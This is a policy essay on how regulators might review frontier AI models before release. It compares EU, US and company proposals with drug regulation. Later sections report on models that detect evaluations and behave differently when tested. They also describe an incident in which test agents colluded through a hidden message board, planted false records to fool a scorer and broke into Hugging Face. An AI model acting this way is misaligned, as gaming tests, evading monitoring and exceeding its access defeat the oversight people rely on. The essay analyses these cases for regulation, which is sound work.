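The July amendments gave countries until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. They also let the AI Office run one for the whole Union, covering products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer's chatbot could qualify, although smaller companies get priority. The office is also responsible for outside assessments of the high-risk products it supervises, but it must hand that work to separate testing bodies. This reduces the risk that officials will approve a product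 because they helped develop it.

It is too early to know whether European exit reports save time, because many of the sandboxes haven't opened yet. Britain's financial regulator has run a sandbox since 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it, compared with companies that didn't enter. They were also more likely to survive. Investors may have felt safer backing a company that the regulator was watching. But the study didn't measure whether the products were safer, and the regulator chose which companies to admit, which may partly explain the results.

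Europe offers developers of general-purpose models a different reward. Those who sign a voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The public gives up less than it would with a shorter review, because this reward doesn't reduce the time for testing a model. The exchange is worthwhile only if the Code requires enough of developers, so it helps that the July amendments require the Commission to publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

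### OpenAI's proposal and release by default

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

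In a commentary on the OpenAI blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology writes that a reviewer without the power to refuse is just a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. Publicity may be enough to make a developer fix an ordinary fault, but it protects much less against a catastrophe, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo.

Khan objects to the deadline mainly because it removes even this protection when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days to test a model, and the law allows 45 days. If four companies submit models on the same day, the teams finish two of them on day 30 and start on the others. On day 45 those are only half tested, and their developers may release them. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic release with a limited extension,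 of which 15 days would be enough in this example.

More money alone might not solve the problem. An earlier draft of a House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, several times what it has now. Khan expects the main constraints to be shortages of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and of secure facilities for classified work. She also points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure some of the dangers OpenAI lists, including loss of control over a model. CAISI would develop these measurements with the companies it tests, which could let those companies influence what counts as dangerous.

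The United States once had release by default for drugs. Under a 1938 law, as *Certified Safe* recounts, the FDA had 60 days to stop an unsafe drug, and the company could start selling it if the agency did nothing. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962 and extended the review period to 180 days.

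Kelsey kept the drug off the market because she could restart the review period. OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention a similar power for CAISI. At a minimum, the review period should begin only when the developer has supplied the complete model and the documents testers need. Otherwise a developer could delay access for three weeks and benefit when CAISI missed the deadline.

A reasonable argument for OpenAI's position is that reviewers who can hold a product indefinitely can block it without ever giving a reason that the company could challenge. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its product. A limited extension would be consistent with that aim if the reviewer had to explain in writing what testing remained.

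### Anthropic's power to block

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) called for developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and continually disclose results and incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a dangerous model or pull it from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

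Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this as authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. A blocked developer can't legally release the model, but one facing only a fine can release it and pay. In the earlier invented example, each day of earlier release was worth $10 million, so releasing 45 days early would be worth $450 million. A fixed fine of $50 million wouldn't stop that developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic would instead tie fines to a company's global annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 1% fine would be $500 million, slightly more than the gain.

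Anthropic's approach gives the public more protection than OpenAI's when a test finds a serious danger. The difference is smaller if the testers find nothing because they had poor tests or too little time.

### Other compulsory schemes

*Certified Safe* would involve the regulator earliest, by requiring developers to get a permit before training. During training, the regulator and developer would work out the final tests. The regulator would list each requirement for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model met it. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. This resembles the early advice that drug companies get on their trials, except that it would be mandatory.

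The same report acknowledges that a regulator may not be able to write a complete list of requirements or find an experiment that reliably tests each one. A developer might also use a model internally without permission, in which case a review before public release would come too late.

Sexton's proposal for Third Way focuses on the release decision. A model that failed its review couldn't go on sale, though the decision would be temporary and reversible where possible. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access before the public. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the vetting. CAISI would find it easier to use classified information, but the White House could interfere with its decisions. Private auditors would be less exposed to that interference, but the developers they judged would pay them.

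*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make disclosure a routine part of AI development. Its rules would cover companies that have started a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would supervise each developer continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. The government would never penalise a developer just for making a truthful disclosure.

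Under ARI's proposal, the government could also halt development, internal use or public release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. This default favours the developer, but it is safer than OpenAI's because officials would only have to file a request within three days, rather than finish testing, to keep the order in force.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require large developers to register before developing or releasing a frontier model. They would provide the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but wouldn't have to disclose anything about the model before training it. They would have to publish their risk assessments of the model by the day of its release.

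The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report to the government at least every six months. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release for up to 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for 90 days at a time. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

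Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether it should be. The developer might release a new model in June, between the auditor's March and September reports. The Secretary's emergency power helps only if somebody has already noticed the danger.

| Design | Is disclosure voluntary? | How early is it? | What does the developer get? | Can the reviewer stop a release? |
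|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | No | Often before training | Nothing | No advance approval, but the Commission can act against a model |
| EU sandbox | Yes | During development | Possibly a quicker assessment, and protection from some fines | It can suspend testing in the sandbox |
| OpenAI | No | Before release | A fixed deadline | No |
| Anthropic | No | Continuing | No special reward | Yes, or deter it with fines |
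| *Certified Safe* | No | Before training | Permission to train | Yes |
| Sexton | No | During development | No special reward | Yes |
| ARI | No | Every quarter | No penalty for truthful disclosure | Yes, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Company details before development, model report by release | No special reward | Yes, in an emergency |

### The case against approval before release

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI models shouldn't need government approval. He points out that developers produce new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A delay of that length would make most models obsolete before release. The American proposals aim for much shorter reviews, but agencies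 may not decide as quickly as the law requires, and Sexton also worries that they can take years to act. Early disclosure could partly answer this objection by letting reviewers prepare while the model trains.

Castro also fears that companies would compete for officials' favour instead of building better models. Sexton shares some of this concern but thinks the White House already decides which models companies can release. The export controls on Fable 5 came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The voluntary system Castro prefers therefore didn't keep politics out. A law with published criteria and court review would make favouritism easier to challenge, though officials would still have room for judgment.

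The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit that leeway by making its emergency orders the only way for the government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the government couldn't have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground. Officials could still have cited another reason, such as ordinary national security.

Castro compares AI models to speech. The United States generally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of requiring approval beforehand, and Castro thinks models deserve similar treatment. This seems reasonable for a model that writes essays, but less convincing for one that can break into a computer network by itself, since the harm comes from what the model does rather than from people reading its output.

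His strongest objection is that American rules wouldn't stop foreign developers from publishing powerful models. If an attacker could download an equally capable foreign model, holding back the American one would achieve little and would cost its developer sales. A review is more useful when the American model is well ahead of those anyone can download, because even a short delay could then give defenders time to repair their systems.

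Castro supports more funding for CAISI and government access to models for testing, and notes that the major developers generally haven't objected to such access. So he disagrees with supporters of compulsory vetting mainly about whether the government should be able to act on the test results.

### What faster review adds when disclosure is already the law

European law already requires early notice, so offering a faster review in return for it would reward developers for obeying the law. American states also require some disclosure, though not before training. California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have partly copied, requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and the evidence behind them (Singer et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Government bodies can then check what the companies disclose.

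A regulator could still offer a faster review in return for more than the law requires, such as a full test plan. But the extra information would have to be worth more than if there were no law. In the earlier detection formula, cutting a review from 30 days to 10 in return for 90 days' notice raised the chance of finding a fault from 78% to 84%, if each day of notice was worth 0.3 days of review. Suppose the law already gives the regulator 90 days' notice, but with less detail, so that each day of notice is worth 0.1 days of review.

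| Arrangement | Equivalent review days | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, no notice | 30 | 78% |
| 30-day review, basic notice required by law | 30 + 9 = 39 | 86% |
| 10-day review, detailed voluntary notice | 10 + 27 = 37 | 84% |

The same offer now slightly reduces the chance of finding the fault. The regulator would do best to get the detailed notice and keep the 30-day review, which would raise the chance to 94%. It could do this by adding the missing items to the legal requirement. A developer must already know its planned computing power, security arrangements and test plan, so a law can demand them and punish false answers.

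It is harder to make a developer disclose what worries its own staff. A company can answer every question on a form and still leave out a strange result from a small experiment. Offering a faster review might not help either, because the regulator couldn't tell whether the company had left anything out and would have to reward it anyway. ARI's promise not to penalise truthful disclosures and its protection for employees who report violations seem better suited to this problem, and neither reduces the time for testing.

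Compulsory disclosure can also give developers a reason to file early without any special reward. Under *Certified Safe*, a developer with an incomplete application would have to wait to train its model, and its expensive computers might sit idle. Filing a complete application early would save the developer time, and the regulator would still have the full period to test the finished model.

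## What the cases have in common, and how far they apply to AI

The programmes described so far combine early contact, speed and lower evidence requirements in different ways, so comparing them gives some idea of which of these does harm.

| Case | Early contact | Faster review | Lower evidence standard | Duties after release | Observed safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review deadlines | No | Yes | No | Ordinary drug monitoring | More safety problems after approvals close to the deadline |
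| Accelerated approval | Not required | Sometimes | Yes | Confirmatory trial, often late | About twice the rate of safety events |
| Breakthrough therapy | Yes | Usually, through priority review | Not formally, but fewer blinded trials | Ordinary drug monitoring | No clear change in side-effect reports |
| Priority vouchers | Some documents 60 days early | Yes | Not formally | Ordinary drug monitoring | Too early to tell |
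| 510(k) devices | Not required | Usually | Yes | Injury reports and recalls | More recalls when the older device was itself under recall |
| Devices approved first in Europe, 2005–2010 | Not required | Unclear | Yes | Safety alerts and recalls | 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls |
| Breakthrough devices | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Some data collected after approval | Recalls about as common as for ordinary 510(k) devices |
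| Change plans for AI devices | Yes, before retraining | Yes, with no second review | No, if the agreed tests are sound | A record of each change | Not yet known |
| Early talks with the nuclear regulator | Yes | Sometimes | No | Inspections | Not measured |
| US review of frontier models | Optional | Yes, up to 30 days | Unclear, because the rules are secret | None published | Almost no public evidence |

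The worst results come from programmes that accepted weaker evidence and from decisions made just before a deadline. Programmes with early contact show no clear increase in harm. This pattern favours offering faster approval in return for early disclosure of a model, as long as the regulator still requires the same tests.

The evidence for it is weak, though. Researchers have measured safety in only two of the programmes with early contact, and both usually came with a faster review, so nobody knows what early contact does by itself. The same pattern could also come from which drugs enter each programme, even if none of the programmes made any difference. The FDA gives breakthrough designation to drugs with strong early results, which might have done well anyway, while accelerated approval mostly goes to toxic drugs for very sick patients. Differences in follow-up also make breakthrough drugs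 look safer by comparison. The main study of their side effects stopped six months after approval, whereas the study that found more safety events after accelerated approval followed drugs for a median of 11.7 years.

The case against rushed decisions and weak evidence is better supported, because some of the research compares similar products approved in the same years. But aducanumab suggests that early contact can carry risks too, since the company and the regulator worked closely together before the drug was approved on weaker evidence.

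All of the cases come from medicine except the nuclear talks and the AI reviews. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firms, has tests that measure the risk, can see the firms testing and developing products, and can enforce its decisions. Where frontier AI doesn't meet these conditions, the medical evidence is a poorer guide.

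### One model, several products

Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so researchers can combine the results from thousands of people. An AI model changes more easily, because the developer can train it further and customers can connect it to new tools. Either change can make it more dangerous.

It can be hard even to count the products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical research. A regulator could reasonably approve Fable and refuse Mythos, although the developer trained only one model.

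Outside testers had a similar problem with Fable 5 in June. When its safeguards flagged a request, testers could count the request as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index. Fable 5's score could therefore partly reflect the older model's answers.

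The safeguards can matter more than the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure during hacking tasks by a factor of more than 100. So a regulator would have to approve a particular combination of model, safeguards and users, much as the FDA approves a drug for a specific use. A filing before training could describe the model, but the developer might not have built the safeguards yet.

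### Known firms

Frontier AI comes closer to meeting this condition, because few companies can afford to train the models and computing providers can notice a large training run.

Carpenter and Ezell see two ways this could change. Cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations build powerful models. A company may also offer the public a product built on another company's model. It can add or remove safeguards, but it may know too little about the model to test it properly.

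OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in. If that is right, a regulator's complete list of the firms that matter could be out of date within a year.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Drug regulators know fairly well what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of similar indicators for catastrophic AI risks may be the most important obstacle to copying the FDA. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on mortgage lenders, but the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

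A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test. They scored how well the model separated the two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. At 0.89, a model given one test and one real conversation would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

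These models were answering a direct question, so the results don't show how often a model thinks about being tested during ordinary work, or whether it then behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they separate these questions.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment using a task that Fable 5.2 could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Reviewers who relied on the labelled test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. But this was one task with an unusually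 obvious label, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. That difference could come from the tasks themselves, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case the model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it, despite having considered that refusing might be right. Recognising a test can therefore make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that earlier studies also disagree. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects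 on the answers of open models.

Developers' own reports don't settle the matter either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. The company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit's records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need that estimate to know whether to correct a test result upwards or downwards.

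Drug researchers deal with a related problem by blinding their trials, and AI testers can attempt something similar by making a test look like ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with real conversations from ChatGPT:

1. They took conversations that users had had with an older model and removed the last reply.
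2. They had the new model write that reply.
3. They counted how often it misbehaved, in 20 categories such as deceiving the user.
4. After the new model's release, they counted again in real conversations and compared the two rates.

The new models treated these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult test questions. Its estimates of the rates were less reliable, and one kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the method was no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better for the behaviours that changed most.

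The method also works better for common faults than for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues tried to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A request that leads to a serious cyberattack might be thousands of times rarer. Testers would still have to look for it with deliberately dangerous tasks, which a model can more easily recognise as tests.

Early disclosure would help a little here. A regulator that knew early what a model was for could collect suitable conversations and build its scoring methods before the model was ready. Public collections of conversations also gave useful, though weaker, predictions, so the regulator wouldn't depend entirely on the developer's records.

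### The break-in at Hugging Face

A regulator can't watch an AI company's private tests the way it can watch a drug trial, and the company may not know what is happening in them either. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to realise what its models were doing during a test.

On 8 July the company restarted a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The set included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them left messages for one another in a system for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

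The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

About 7% of the records that METR examined also contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. These were small and easy to notice, and they seemed meant to fool the automatic scorer more than to deceive people. Still, an AI regulator can't assume, as a drug regulator can, that the product being tested won't alter its own records.

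A deployment review would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of it, which was for internal research. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation for the research group Redwood Research, estimates that a version of GPT-5.6 accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release by 8 July, but OpenAI ran these internal tests with fewer safeguards than the public product had.

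The notes had begun during a training run in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant these earlier signs of trouble were. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and the agents rebuilt it within days. A regulator that relied on reports from those leaders would have known no more than they did.

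An early filing that described the isolation system would probably not have revealed the weakness, because the agents used software flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had also left its monitoring of the models' reasoning switched off for these tests. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If developers had to list in the filing which internal tests they would monitor, the gap could have been revealed. They can provide that list before training, without predicting what the model will be able to do.

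We know this much partly because OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but it controlled the terms. Three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI limited them to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May. It could also redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI redacted nothing important to them beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges, as it did for its earlier pilot, that wanting to keep companies cooperating affected some of its decisions, this time about the report's text. A regulator with the legal right to inspect would have less reason to worry about keeping companies cooperative.

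### Enforcement

Doctors and insurers help enforce the FDA's decisions. Doctors are reluctant to prescribe an unapproved drug and insurers to pay for it, so a company that skipped approval would struggle to find customers. Few institutions play a similar role in AI. A business can start using a new model within minutes, and no professional has to prescribe it.

Close supervision also takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures showing that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The budget of the federal center that tests frontier models would pay for perhaps a few dozen specialists. The export controls on Fable 5 showed that the government can take a product off the market quickly, but checking whether a developer has run all the tests it promised is harder.

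A dangerous model can also cause harm in countries whose laws don't apply to its developer. Countries might also compete for AI companies by relaxing their rules. The opposite happened with drugs. Europe once had easier approval standards than the United States, but moved towards the stricter American ones.

Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles have to be permanent. In 1906, American law let the government act against a drug only after it was on sale, and review before sale came in the 1930s. The FDA's methods took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and an AI regulator may not have that long.

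### Models that stay inside the company

Under the proposed exchange, a developer benefits when it releases a model. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug before approval, so a faster review is valuable to it. But an AI company can use a model to write code and do research before anyone outside the company has access.

Anthropic already does this with models it doesn't plan to sell. In August it said that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called the model one of many exploratory versions. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the model's abilities.

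*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, from more than two dozen sources, that by November people at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point.

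In the earlier invented example, a risky firm expected to lose $100 million by disclosing, but accepted an offer of 20 days because it was worth $200 million. Suppose there is only a 40% chance that the firm will release the model at all. The offer is then worth $80 million on average, so the firm refuses if the regulator can also restrict internal use and disclosure is as risky as before. A safe firm, which expected to lose only $10 million, would still accept. If the regulator can restrict only releases, the expected loss from disclosing falls too. The risky firm might still file, but the regulator would have no power over the model while it stayed inside the company.

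An unreleased drug usually goes unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a company can use an unreleased AI model internally every day, and someone could steal it. A faster deployment review gives a developer no reason to disclose a model that it never intends to release, however dangerous the model is. The regulator would need to offer another reward for disclosing those models, or rely on a legal duty to disclose them. That duty would have to begin at training or internal use, as several of the American proposals would allow.

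### Taking a product back

A regulator can take more risk with an early approval if it can reverse it. As a rough guide,

total harm = harm per day × (days to notice + days to remove)

For drugs, both periods can last years, as they did with Makena.

A developer can switch off a hosted model much faster, so most of the delay is the time it takes to notice the problem. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI then stopped the tests and blocked access to the main model. These steps couldn't undo the break-in, and passwords the agents had stolen would have stayed dangerous until their owners changed them. The formula is therefore a poor guide to a harm that happens all at once, such as an attack on a power grid.

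Switching a model off can also make it harder to study. According to a LessWrong discussion of the investigation, METR couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A regulator should keep a secure copy available to investigators, as drug companies keep samples from each batch.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, however long it has. It can delete the original files, but it can't delete other people's copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. A regulator could ask the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. If users found faults in that time, the developer could still fix or withdraw the model. The developer would probably object that this gave up much of the advantage of an open model, and it would gain little from an expedited review if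 it had to wait to publish anyway.

### Reporting harm after release

Lighter review before release is easier to defend if someone is watching for harm afterwards. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow only 72 hours and will fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. In the invented example above, a developer would earn $1 million by releasing less than three hours sooner.

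A short deadline helps only if the company recognises the incident. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a critical incident and the reporting period began with the alert on 19 July, the New York deadline would have been 22 July and the California one 3 August. OpenAI had already disclosed its involvement on 21 July, so neither rule would have led to earlier disclosure. The useful information was the message board that staff saw in May, which may not have seemed serious enough to report.

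METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more across the major companies. A log of minor incidents could help a regulator notice a pattern before it led to serious harm, but only if someone read the log. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the decisions that California still has to get right.

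Drug monitoring draws on more sources than AI monitoring. The FDA hears from doctors and patients as well as companies, and it can search medical records for harms that nobody reported. But it often can't turn the number of reports into a rate. A developer that hosts its model can, because it can count both incidents and conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. In principle, AI monitoring could be better than drug monitoring. But Williams and colleagues left out business customers and programmers who connect their own software to the model, and a developer can't count anything once people run published weights on their own computers.

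Medicine also shows how slowly companies can deliver promised follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%) and submitted another 8 studies for review. In five years an AI developer would have replaced its model several times, so a study that late would describe a product hardly anyone still used. An AI regulator would need results within weeks or months, while it could still restrict the model or change the tests for the next one.
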